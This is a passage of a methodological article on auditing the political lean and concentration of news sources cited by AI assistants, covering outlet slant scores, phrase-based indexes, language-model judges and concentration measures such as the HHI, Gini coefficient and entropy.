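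Yang's regression also gives little support to the ranking by ratio. It covers English answers that cite at least one news source, and adjusts for the type of question and the user's country. Google's left-leaning share was 4.0 points higher than Perplexity's and OpenAI's was 2.8 points lower, and both gaps were statistically significant. OpenAI's right-leaning share was 0.4 points lower than Perplexity's, which was not a statistically significant gap. The difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning shares is a better headline number than the ratio, provided that the auditor prints all three shares beside it.

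### Moving the cut-offs

Cut-offs turn small differences between outlets into large ones. An outlet at −0.34 counts as fully left-leaning, while one at −0.32 counts the same as one at 0. This matters most when an assistant relies heavily on a few outlets. The Associated Press received 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 2.0% from Google's and 0.9% from Perplexity's. Yang labels it centre. If another score or cut-off classified it as left-leaning, OpenAI's left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to 26.7%, above Perplexity's.

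The mean score avoids cut-offs, but it can reverse a ranking too. In an invented example, two assistants each cite 100 pages. The first cites 85 from outlets at −0.30 and 15 from outlets at −0.40. The second cites 75 from outlets at 0 and 25 from outlets at −0.40. The first has the lower mean (−0.315, against −0.10), although the second cites more pages from outlets at −0.40.

| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
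|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning share, cut-off at −0.33 | 15% | 25% |
| Left-leaning share, cut-off at −0.25 | 100% | 25% |
| Mean score | −0.32 | −0.10 |

With Yang's cut-off, the second assistant leans further left than the first, but with a slightly lower cut-off or the mean, the first leans much further left. Yang reports shares, not means, so the published table can't show whether the outlets in the large centre group sit near 0 or near −0.33. But the mean depends on where the scale puts its zero, and a mix of extreme outlets from both sides can have the same mean as a list of moderate ones.

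Auditors can also divide the outlets into equal groups instead of using fixed cut-offs. Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources* describes collections that split sites into fifths, from those tweeted mostly by Democrats to those tweeted mostly by Republicans. The middle group depends on which sites are on the list. If someone adds a hundred conservative blogs, some outlets will move from the middle to the left without having changed.

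No cut-off is inherently correct, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results, repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser one, and report any change in the ranking. Anyone can repeat Yang's calculation with other cut-offs, because the study's code and the Search Arena conversations are public.

### Hard cases

Yahoo, which is labelled centre, received 2.7% of Perplexity's news citations in Yang's data. But Yahoo republishes articles from news agencies and other outlets, so the label may not describe the writer or the text. Braghieri and colleagues found that identical agency articles got different audience scores when outlets with different leanings published them. The auditor can record the organisation that wrote the page, as the better guide to slant, and the site that hosts it, to show which company benefits from the link.

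Foreign outlets are a bigger problem because DomainDemo's scores come from American voters. The score for *El País*, for example, reflects which Americans post links to a Spanish newspaper. Yang's tables label *El País*, *Le Monde*, Al Jazeera, *The Hindu*, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business outlet RBC as left-leaning. Those among each company's 20 most cited outlets account for 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 left-leaning points, 4.6 of Google's 26.3 and 2.8 of Perplexity's 23.6. An American audience score can also mislead in the other direction. Russian state-funded RT scored near zero in the data of Green and colleagues, who explain that its ideology doesn't fit neatly into American party politics. In an audit of American politics, foreign outlets belong in a separate group unless a rater has assessed their coverage of the United States.

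Some newspapers have news and opinion pages that lean different ways. Green and colleagues listed the *Wall Street Journal* stories with the most lopsided audiences. The ten that Republicans favoured most were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten that Democrats favoured most were all news reports whose content was good for Democrats and bad for Republicans. An assistant that cited only the *Journal*'s editorials would get the same score for the paper as one that cited only its reporting.

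The problem extends well beyond the *Journal*. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the variation in slant among articles from some 100 American outlets is within outlets rather than between them. Green and colleagues had people judge which party would like each of 1,000 stories. These judgments correlated at 0.75 with the score of the story's own audience and at 0.55 with the outlet's score. The gap would be smaller for typical stories, because the researchers oversampled stories whose audience was unusual for the outlet. They also found that outlet scores are most often misleading for outlets near the centre, and about three-quarters or more of the citations in Yang's table are to centre outlets. Auditors can at least separate news from opinion, often by checking for the word "opinion" in the web address.

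Government pages need their own label. A government site's audience score may change when a new party takes office, and a score based on old tweets will describe the previous administration. Counting official pages as centre also hides slant in the other sources. Suppose an assistant gives 60 citations to government sites, 30 to left-leaning outlets and 10 to right-leaning ones. The left leads by 20 points if the official pages count as centre, and by 50 points if the auditor counts only news outlets. Both numbers are useful, but readers need to know which one the auditor is reporting.

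Ownership is enough to label a party newspaper such as *Akahata*, which the Japanese Communist Party publishes. Few Americans share links to it, so a score based on its American audience would be missing or nearly meaningless.

The hardest sites to label are those that hide their affiliation. A campaign or its allies may run a site that looks like a small-town newspaper. Such a site may be too new for human raters to have scored and have too few shares for an audience score. If a language model's training data didn't include the site, its rating can only be based on the site's name, and GPT-4 did worst on unpopular sites even when it gave a rating. The auditor has to look up who owns and pays for the site, and should then label it as campaign material, whatever its name suggests.

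### A labelling routine

These problems call for a fixed order of work, which the auditor should write down before comparing the assistants.

1. Sort every cited site by type, such as news outlet, government, party or campaign, advocacy group, reference site and social media. About 60% of the citations in Yang's data went to sites that the study did not classify at all.
2. Give each news outlet two scores that come from different methods, such as an audience score and a human rating. Two scores based on Twitter users would share the same weaknesses. The GitHub user gitronald, in *domains*, has gathered several published sets into one collection, including those of Robertson and colleagues, Bakshy and colleagues and AllSides. These ratings date from 2018 or earlier, so the auditor should check for newer ones.
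3. Keep both labels when they disagree, and calculate the result with each.
4. List every unscored site with its number of citations. A language model can suggest labels for these sites, but a person should confirm them.
5. Have two people with different politics hand-code the most cited sites, including those that already have scores, without knowing which assistant cited them. They should look at the owner and at a sample of the cited pages.

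Hand-coding needs a second person because even careful raters disagree. Braghieri and colleagues hired two experts to rate articles, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.56 at first. The correlation rose to 0.72 after a third person reviewed the 6% of articles on which the two had disagreed about the direction of the slant. The auditor can also have a third person review disputed sites, and should report how often the coders disagreed.

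The most cited sites are worth coding first because mislabelling them would distort the result most. For sites that remain unscored, the auditor can calculate a range, as for unread pages. Suppose that of 1,000 news citations, 250 go to left-leaning outlets, 550 to centre ones, 100 to right-leaning ones and 100 to unscored sites. The left-leaning share minus the right-leaning share is 15 percentage points if the unscored sites are all centre, 25 if they all lean left and 5 if they all lean right. If the coders then find that 60 of the unscored citations go to centre outlets, the range narrows to between 11 and 19 points.

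## Measuring slant in the text itself

An outlet's slant score describes its average article, but an assistant retrieves particular articles, which may lean quite differently. The assistant's answer doesn't come from an outlet, so it has no such score. If auditors score the text instead, they can put the retrieved pages and the answer on one scale and check whether the answer leans further than its sources. They can also use this score as the outcome measure in experiments that swap the sources.

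### Counting think tanks

Economists developed measures of this kind for newspapers and television. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) counted how often news outlets, and members of Congress in their speeches, cited 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups. The liberal organisation Americans for Democratic Action had already scored each member on their votes. If a newspaper cited one think tank twice as often as another, it received the score typical of a member who cited the two in the same ratio. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide whether a think tank was left-wing or right-wing. Every outlet except the *Washington Times* and Fox News' *Special Report* scored to the left of the average member of Congress.

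Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, disputed the method's assumption that reporters and politicians choose think tanks in the same way. A reporter with a technical question about the budget may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities because its analysts know the subject, while a politician is looking for an ally. If more of the recognised experts work for left-leaning groups, reporters will cite those groups more than Congress does, even if the reporters have no political preference. Groseclose and Milyo found that their results barely changed when they controlled for signs of a think tank's quality, such as staff with the title "economist". Nyhan replied that these signs are poor measures of expertise, since they put the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group, in the same category as RAND.

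The objection applies equally to assistants. An assistant answering a question about the minimum wage may cite the Center because it published the most detailed figures. Counting think tank citations is easy and shows which organisations supply an assistant's facts, but it is weak evidence of slant.

### An index built from phrases

Nyhan recommended starting instead with the method Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used in *What Drives Media Slant?*, which compares the language of newspapers with that of the two parties in Congress. Their main example is the federal tax on the property of people who have died. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called it the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year. For the more conservative *Washington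 Times*, the ratio was 1.3.

Gentzkow and Shapiro did not pick such phrases by hand. They took the two-word and three-word phrases in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the official transcript, after dropping words such as "the" and reducing the rest to their roots. They removed procedural phrases that newspapers almost never print and phrases so common that they say little about politics. Then they ranked the remainder with a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the parties' use of a phrase departs from what equal use would produce. Let r and d be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R and D the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is:

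(rD − dR)² / [(r + d)(r + R)(d + D)(R + D)]

The textbook version also multiplies this by the total number of phrases, which is the same for every phrase of a given length and so doesn't affect the ranking. If the parties speak about the same amount and the phrase is rare, the textbook version is close to (r − d)² / (r + d), which gives about 272 for "death tax", 92 for "estate tax" and 1 for a phrase that a single Republican used once. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have ranked the phrase used once highest, because its ratio is infinite. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-ranking phrases of each length.

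The next step links each of the 1,000 phrases to ideology. As their measure of a member's ideology, Gentzkow and Shapiro used George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase they fitted a straight line across all members:

f = a + b × ideology

Here f is the phrase's share of the member's total uses of the 1,000 phrases. The intercept is a, and the slope b is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more.

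To score a newspaper, they computed the same shares f from its articles and found the ideology that best fits all 1,000 lines at once:

score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Phrases with steeper slopes affect the score more, and phrases with a slope of zero don't affect it at all. The score estimates how Republican a member's district would be if the member talked like the newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro computed it for 433 daily papers and stress that it compares papers with one another, not with unbiased reporting.

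They first checked the index by applying the formula to members of Congress, whose scores had a correlation of 0.61 with their actual ideology. Ideology therefore explains about 37% of the variation in the scores (0.61 squared), and the other 63% is noise. They expect roughly the same share of noise among newspapers. They then compared the newspapers' scores with readers' ratings on the website Mondo Times and found a modest correlation of 0.40, though most papers had only a few ratings and the readers were judging opinion pages as well as news.

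Gentzkow and Shapiro also had to exclude the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper that scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed "African American", a phrase that Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans. The phrase described the community the paper covered, not the paper's position on any policy. The same problem can arise when scoring a batch of answers about one topic, because a single phrase that the topic requires can determine the score.

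### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant many questions about inheritance and builds a small index from two phrases. The numbers are invented. "Death tax" has a = −0.1 and b = 1.2, and "estate tax" has a = 1.1 and b = −1.2. The retrieved passages use "death tax" 6 times and "estate tax" 14 times, so the shares are 0.30 and 0.70:

score = [1.2 × (0.30 + 0.1) − 1.2 × (0.70 − 1.1)] / (1.2² + 1.2²) = 0.96 / 2.88 = 0.33

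The answers use the phrases 9 and 11 times, which gives 1.32 / 2.88 = 0.46.

| Text | "Death tax" | "Estate tax" | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 6 | 14 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Answers | 9 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The language of the passages resembles that of a member of Congress whose district gave Bush a third of the vote, and the language of the answers resembles that of a member whose district was nearly even. The answers score to the right of their sources, but each score depends on only 20 uses, which is too few to show a real difference in slant. With two phrases, the score simplifies to (f + 0.1) / 1.2, where f is the share of uses that are "death tax", so its standard error is √(f(1 − f)/20) / 1.2, or about 0.09 for both texts. The difference between the scores is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.126 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.37.

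The auditor would need about 160 uses of the phrases in each text to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, and more if the uses aren't independent. A writer who uses "death tax" once will probably use it again, so the auditor should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole answers, as for shares of citations.

The index is more useful for comparing two texts than for placing one of them left or right of centre, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean neutral. With the same invented coefficients, the actual ratios for 2005 would give the *Washington Post* a score of 0.14 and the *Washington Times* 0.45. Even the conservative paper falls on the Democratic side of 0.5, because "estate tax" is also the ordinary legal name.

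### What changes when an assistant writes the text

The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the index's 1,000 phrases more than 13,000 times in the year, and newspapers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged over 4,000 uses. A 300-word answer from an AI assistant might contain two or three. A score for one answer would be almost entirely noise, so an auditor has to pool the answers for each assistant and topic before computing a score.

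The phrases also go out of date. The 2005 list has "Saddam Hussein" and "oil for food scandal" on the Republican side and "Rosa Parks" and "nuclear option" on the Democratic side. A phrase can also move from one party to the other. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019), a study of the language of Congress from 1873 to 2016, estimates that Republicans said "minimum wage" about twice as often as Democrats in 1987 and 1988. By 2005 it was one of the most Democratic phrases in the *Record*. Any answer to a question about the minimum wage has to use the phrase, so an index from 2005 would count every answer on the subject as left-leaning.

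The remedy is to refit the index on recent speeches and drop any phrase that merely names the topic. The remaining phrases should be competing terms for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax." Dropping the topic phrases probably loses little information about party, because Gentzkow and colleagues found that a speaker's choice of words within a topic reveals much more about party than the choice of topic does.

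News agencies need different treatment as well. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out Associated Press articles because some newspapers don't archive them and the aim was to measure each paper's own reporting. An audit of assistants can't leave out agency articles, because some assistants cite the agencies heavily. The weights come from speeches in Congress, so an auditor can apply them to agency copy without changing the formula. However, the comparison with readers' ratings covered only newspapers, so it doesn't show that the index works on agency copy.

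A phrase count also can't distinguish using a term from reporting that someone else uses it. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven of their phrases and found that 10% of the uses were inside quotation marks, but for "death tax" it was 36%. The problem may well be worse for assistants, because they often describe each side's arguments. "Opponents call it a death tax" adds to the Republican count even though the assistant hasn't adopted the term. An auditor can compute the score once for the full text and again without quotations and sentences that attribute a view to one side. The first score measures all the partisan language a reader sees, and the second measures only what the assistant uses as its own wording.

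Countries outside the United States may have no pair of parties to compare, but the formula also works with any numerical score that places speakers on a line. Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, cite a study that used a related model to place the manifestos of French parliamentary candidates between left and right. But someone has to decide where each party belongs, and a party may be left-wing on welfare and right-wing on immigration. In such a country, a separate index for each policy area is safer than one for politics as a whole.

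### Differences that arise by chance

Gentzkow and colleagues showed that using the text under study to choose which phrases signal slant can give very misleading results when there are many possible phrases and little text. Auditors could run into this problem if, for instance, they look for words that one assistant uses and another doesn't.

Suppose two assistants choose their words in exactly the same way, each drawing 100 phrases at random from a stock of 1,000. An auditor shown a single phrase could then identify which assistant produced it only 50% of the time, by guessing. But about 90% of the phrases in one assistant's text will be missing from the other's by chance, so an auditor who relied on those counts would wrongly conclude that a single phrase identifies the assistant about 95% of the time.

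The same thing happens in real data. Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million uses of 508,352 different phrases, still too little text for so large a vocabulary. Their uncorrected estimates implied that the parties' language differed no more in recent years than in the past. They then assigned speakers to parties at random and repeated the calculation. A random label has no connection with what a speaker says, so the result should have been 50% in every session of Congress. Instead it was far above 50%, and it rose and fell over the years much as the estimate from the real labels did.

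They corrected the bias in two ways. The leave-out method scores each speaker's phrases with party frequencies computed from everyone else's speeches, so a speaker's own chance choices can't make those phrases look partisan. The penalised method fits a model in which each phrase has a baseline popularity α and a party effect φ, and chooses the values that minimise:

misfit to the data + λ|φ|

The penalty λ pulls φ to zero unless the evidence for a party difference is strong. With either correction, the random labels gave results close to 50%. With the penalised method, a listener who heard an average one-minute speech (about 33 of the phrases) had a 54% chance of correctly guessing the speaker's party in the 1870s, 57% in 1990 and 73% by 2008.

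In an audit, this bias would make an assistant that writes short answers look more distinctive than one that writes long answers. When scoring the answers to one question, the auditor can compute the weights from the answers to all the other questions, then shuffle the labels and rerun the analysis. If the shuffled labels give 60% when they should give 50%, a result of 62% with the real labels means very little.

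Weights fixed in advance from speeches in Congress largely avoid this bias. Short answers make the average score noisier but don't push it to one side. The bias returns if the auditor averages each answer's distance from the centre, ignoring direction, because noise alone will make every short answer look slanted.

### Scoring single passages

To find out which of several retrieved passages is slanted, an auditor has to score each one separately. In an earlier version of *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Galletta and Ash cut the transcripts of some 40,000 television programmes from 2005 to 2008 into 80-word snippets, about the length of a retrieved passage. They trained a model to tell Fox News from CNN and MSNBC by the frequency of 2,000 two-word phrases. The model was right 73% of the time on snippets it had not seen, about as often as college students who read the snippets (73% to 78%).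 The researchers then scored the opening words of millions of local newspaper articles by their similarity to Fox.

Similarity to a television channel is an imperfect measure of slant. The phrases that distinguished the channels included "Sean Hannity" and "Anderson Cooper", so the model relied partly on presenters' names. In the later version, Widmer and colleagues replaced the transcripts with speeches in Congress and adopted the penalised method. They multiply each phrase's share of an article by its party effect φ, add up the results, and classify the article as Republican-leaning if the sum is above zero. A newspaper's slant is the share of its articles classified as Republican-leaning.

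The new model classed 71% of Republican speeches as right-wing, but also 42% of Democratic ones. If the parties gave equal numbers of speeches, it would be right about 65% of the time, even on the speeches it was trained on. It classed 48% of Fox's cable news transcripts and 34% of MSNBC's as right-wing. Another 17% of the cable transcripts scored exactly zero, the score for a text with none of the predictive phrases.

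A label on one passage is therefore weak evidence, but a share over many passages can still be informative if the auditor corrects for the errors. The television model labelled 70% of Fox snippets as Fox and 23% of the CNN and MSNBC snippets as Fox. If a fraction x of the retrieved passages truly resembles Fox, the expected share with that label is:

0.70x + 0.23(1 − x)

An observed share of 35% then means x is about a quarter. The correction works only if the model makes the same errors on web pages as it did on television transcripts, which is doubtful, so the auditor should measure the error rates again on a hand-labelled sample of retrieved pages.

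### Language models as judges

Phrase counts miss much of what makes a text one-sided. An answer could give four paragraphs to the case for raising the minimum wage and one to the case against, all in neutral vocabulary, and score as balanced. A language model can take into account what an article leaves out, the order of its arguments and which claims it hedges. But its rating depends on the prompt and on where the model places the political centre.

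In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label documents used to train other models. They instructed the models to label each document left, neutral or right based on its wording, its political positions and what it covers or omits. They tested 14 prompts on five models, using articles that experts had labelled for Braghieri and colleagues. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines how many of the articles the experts gave that label the model finds, and how often the model is correct when it uses the label.

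Scores for some models depended heavily on the prompt. They ranged from 0.51 to 0.72 for the open model Llama 3.3 and from 0.49 to 0.74 for GPT-5.4 mini. The prompt that worked best for Llama worked worst for GPT-5.4 mini, so an auditor who changes the judge model has to test the prompts again.

The prompt that Ceron and colleagues chose also gives examples of partisan vocabulary, listing "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, much as Congress used them in 2005. A judge that took the list literally would count a plain guide to estate tax law as evidence of a left lean. The list is only one part of the prompt, and the study doesn't report how much it affects the labels. An auditor can measure its effect by having the judge label the same texts with and without it.

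#### Agreement with people

The final judge in that study combined two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on 2,923 articles. Its performance differed between the political sides.

| Experts' label | Articles | Share the judge found | Share of the judge's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,148 | 59% | 83% |
| Neutral | 1,148 | 86% | 65% |
| Right | 627 | 75% | 80% |

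The judge often labelled left-leaning articles neutral. Given 100 articles from each side, it would recognise about 59 of the left-leaning ones and 75 of the right-leaning ones, so a balanced set of sources would seem to lean right. An audit that uses a judge should report the share of articles the judge recognises on each side and correct for these shares, as with the television model.

#### When the judge shares the slant

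The gap may exist because the models treat left-leaning language as normal. The results fit that explanation, but they could also mean that the left-leaning articles in the sample were subtler. If the models do treat such language as normal, a judge that shares the assistant's lean may overlook that lean in the answers, just as it may when rating outlets.

Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it might not remove a shared lean, because that judge may have learned from similar text. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one in six sets of training data. Their own judge labelled the documents and tends to miss left-leaning texts, so the real imbalance may be larger. The four sets used in the first stages of training closely resembled one another (average correlation 0.96). Across eight policy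 issues, models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions in their training documents, though this doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' views.

#### Anchor texts

A judge rating a text from left to right must supply its own centre unless it has anchor texts to compare the text to. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model write two anchors for each topic, one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer. The judge then places new answers between them on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint. The purpose was to train a model to write more even answers, but auditors can use the same scale to measure slant. For the minimum wage, one anchor might argue that a rise lifts families out of poverty, and the other that it keeps young workers from getting their first job. The auditor can put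 both anchors in the prompt and score the retrieved pages and the answer against them.

The midpoint is only as fair as the anchors. If the left-leaning anchor is a careful policy brief and the right-leaning one is a rant, a moderately conservative answer will land near the middle. In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the anchors and also judged the answers during training, so any lean it has could have affected both. An auditor can have people from both parties edit the anchors until each side accepts its own as a fair statement of its case.

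For the final results, Phan and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-5.5 because models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. GPT-5.5 compared pairs of answers about opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and looked for differences in framing. It ranked its own answers fourth among the seven leading models, so it was not simply favouring itself. Other judges ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is a good reason to trust a ranking of assistants more than any one assistant's score, although judges that share a bias could also agree on a ranking.

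#### Testing the judge

Before relying on a judge, an auditor can test it on pairs of passages that are identical except that the political sides are swapped. On a five-point scale from left to right, if the left-leaning version gets a 2, the right-leaning one should get a 4. If the right-leaning one gets a 5, the judge is rating it as more slanted than its left-leaning equivalent. It also helps to remove outlet and author names, so that the judge can't rely on their reputations, and to put the left-leaning anchor first in only half the prompts.

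People should also label at least a couple of hundred of the texts without seeing the judge's scores. The labellers should include supporters of both parties, because a panel from one side could miss the same slant that the judge misses. The phrase index is a useful second check because its errors come from vocabulary rather than from what a model has learned to treat as normal. If the index and the judge give conflicting scores for a batch of answers, someone should read the answers before the auditor reports either score.

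## Measuring how concentrated the sources are

Leaning scores don't measure how heavily an assistant depends on a few outlets. Economists who study industries and incomes have several ways to measure such concentration. Each reduces a list of outlets and their shares to one number, but which assistant's sources look more concentrated can depend on the measure used.

### Top shares and the HHI

The simplest measure is the combined share of citations that go to the top k outlets. In Yang's data, the 20 news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most received 67.3% of those models' news citations. The figure was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. A top-20 share is easy to explain, but it ignores how citations are distributed among those 20 outlets. Twenty outlets with 3.4% each would give about the same total as OpenAI's list, in which Reuters had 22.8% and the Associated Press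 12.2%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by summing the squares of each outlet's percentage share of citations. Ten equal outlets give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and five equal outlets give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% give 3,400. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same outlet. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally used outlets that would produce the same HHI.

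Yang doesn't report an HHI, but the published shares of the top 20 outlets nearly determine it for OpenAI. Reuters contributes 520 points (22.8²), the Associated Press 149 and the other 18 listed outlets 129, for a total of 798. The remaining 32.7% of citations went to outlets outside the top 20, each with at most 0.4%, the share of the twentieth outlet. These citations would add almost nothing if they were spread over a very large number of outlets, and at most 13 points if 81 outlets had 0.4% each and one had 0.3%. OpenAI's HHI therefore lies between 798 and 811, which corresponds to an effective number of about 12 outlets.

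The same method gives a much wider range for Google, because the listed outlets contribute only 63 points and the other 68.1% of citations could add as many as 61 more. The number of different outlets narrows the range. Google's models cited 881 outlets, so the citations outside the top 20 were split among 861 outlets rather than an unlimited number, and each of those received at least one of the 5,396 citations.

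| Company | News outlets cited | HHI, from top-20 shares alone | HHI, using the number of outlets too | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 798–811 | 799–808 | 12 |
| Google | 881 | 63–124 | 68–111 | 90–146 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 49–106 | 52–100 | 100–192 |

OpenAI's models clearly have the most concentrated sources. The ranges for Google and Perplexity overlap, so ranking them requires computing the HHI from the full data.

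Whether 800 is high depends on the comparison. Yang describes the citations of OpenAI's models as highly concentrated, but they are well below 1,800, the level above which US competition authorities called a market highly concentrated in 2004. That threshold is meant to prevent companies from raising prices, not to determine how many newsrooms an assistant should draw on.

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, found that the HHIs for four AI tools in Britain were far above the 2017 HHIs for search, social media, news aggregators and direct visits to news sites. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, a single brand received 34% of each tool's journalistic citations on average, which alone adds 1,156 points to the HHI. Nielsen also mentions French research that suggests an HHI near 2,000. But the 2017 figures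 come mostly from tracking real users, while those for the AI tools come from 100 invented questions, so some of the gap may reflect the choice of questions.

As with leaning, the denominator matters: Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but only about 4% of all their citations.

Small samples also make an assistant's sources look more concentrated than they are. With n independent citations, the measured HHI exceeds the true one by about 10,000/n on average. If the true HHI is 100, a sample of 100 citations will show about 199 on average. The auditor can avoid most of this bias by pairing each citation only with citations from answers to other questions and calculating the share of pairs in which both go to the same outlet.

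### The long tail and the Gini coefficient

Yang measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use mainly for incomes. It is the average difference in citations between all pairs of outlets, divided by twice the average number of citations per outlet. It equals 0 if every outlet receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one outlet among many receives nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity's citations are more concentrated than Google's by this measure, but less concentrated by top-20 share.

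Yang attributes the reversal to the long tail of outlets that Perplexity's models cited only once or twice. As a hypothetical example, an assistant that cites ten outlets ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 1,000. If it then cites ten more outlets once each, users see a wider range of outlets and the HHI falls to 835. But the Gini coefficient rises to 0.41, because half the outlets now have far fewer citations than the other half.

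The coefficient treats an outlet with one citation as a sign of inequality and leaves out an outlet with none. The auditor can correct this by calculating it over the same list of outlets for every assistant, with zeros where an assistant never cited one. If an assistant cited U of the N outlets on the list, the new value is:

1 − (U/N) × (1 − old value)

When calculated across the 1,795 news outlets in Yang's data, the coefficients become 0.93 for OpenAI, 0.85 for Google and 0.82 for Perplexity. The three now rank in the same order as they do by top-20 share.

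The length of the tail also depends on how much data the auditor has. Perplexity's models supplied 19,826 news citations, nearly four times as many as Google's, and a larger sample picks up more of the rarely cited outlets. A fair comparison would use the same number of citations from each company. Even then, the Gini coefficient can't show how many outlets an assistant uses, because it is 0 whenever all outlets are cited equally, whether there are two or a thousand.

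### Entropy

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is less sensitive than the HHI to the largest outlets. If p is an outlet's share as a fraction, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p ln p

Raising e to the power H gives another effective number of outlets. Like the HHI version, it equals 10 when ten outlets have equal shares. When shares are unequal, the entropy version is larger because it gives more weight to rare outlets.

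For OpenAI's models, the simple count is 707 outlets, the entropy-based count is between 46 and 69, and the HHI-based count is 12. Entropy is better for auditing whether small publishers get any exposure, and the HHI is better for auditing dependence on the biggest ones. But calculating the entropy-based count exactly requires the full list of citations. Google's published shares only narrow it to between about 160 and 470.

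### Overlap between assistants

None of these measures shows whether two assistants rely on the same outlets. If they do, a user who checks one against the other may be reading the same reporting twice.

Yang measured overlap with cosine similarity, which compares two assistants' shares for each outlet. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the assistants have no outlets in common. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. Google's and Perplexity's models were moderately similar to each other, at about 0.53 on average, while OpenAI's averaged below 0.33 with either company's models.

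Overlap can look very different depending on the formula. Suppose two assistants each give 60 of their 100 citations to the same news agency and spread the remaining 40 over 40 outlets that the other never cites.

| Measure of overlap | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlets cited by both, as a share of outlets cited by either | 1% |
| Shared citations (the smaller of the two shares for each outlet, added up) | 60% |
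| Cosine similarity | 0.99 |

The first figure gives the agency the same weight as each of the other 80 outlets, while the cosine depends almost entirely on the agency. The middle figure is the easiest to interpret because it measures how much of the two source lists is the same.

### The index a court rejected

Regulators faced similar choices when measuring the diversity of news in a city. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, wanted to restrict mergers between newspapers, television and radio only where the mergers threatened the range of viewpoints, so it adapted the HHI into a Diversity Index. The FCC used a survey to weight each medium by its importance for local news: 33.8% for broadcast television, 28.8% for newspapers, 24.9% for radio and 12.5% for the internet. It divided each medium's weight equally among the outlets in a city, added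 up the weights of outlets with the same owner, squared each owner's total and summed the squares.

In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the HHI as a starting point but rejected how the FCC had applied it. The FCC had given outlets of the same type equal weight, so a community college's television station in New York counted for 1.5%, more than the 1.4% for the *New York Times* and its owner's radio station together. The FCC had also left out cable television because it doubted that cable provided much independent local news, yet it counted the internet, where most local news came from the websites of newspapers and television stations. The court held that a site that merely republishes a newspaper's reporting adds no independent viewpoint.

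The FCC's limits didn't follow from its own results either. In cities with five television stations, the FCC would have allowed a newspaper to combine with one television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which raised the index by 393 points on average. It would have banned a newspaper from combining with two television stations, even though that raised the index less, by 376 points.

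The court told the FCC to justify its limits or change them. The FCC kept trying to relax its ownership rules, and the same panel of judges rejected each attempt in substantial part, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) complained to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court reversed the last of those rulings in 2021, but that case concerned a later set of rules, not the Diversity Index.

An auditor who only counts the outlets an assistant cites gives each one equal weight, as the FCC did. If each of the 707 outlets had an equal share of OpenAI's news citations, the HHI would be 14 instead of about 800. The British media regulator Ofcom (2015) warns that the number of available news sources offers little insight without data on how much people use each one.

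### Shares of attention

The economist Andrea Prat raises two more objections to the Diversity Index in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One is that the index ignored how much political news each outlet carries. Yang's figures have the same problem, since Google's top 20 include TechRadar, Healthline and the comics site CBR.

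The other objection is that the index left out what else people read and watch. An owner can more easily mislead voters who have no other source. Prat's remedy is the attention share, which is the fraction of each person's news time spent on a source, averaged over everyone.

Prat illustrates attention share with an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million watch only the first television channel. Five million divide their time equally between the second channel and a newspaper, and another five million divide theirs equally among the second channel and three other sources. Both channels have ten million viewers, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second only 18.75%.

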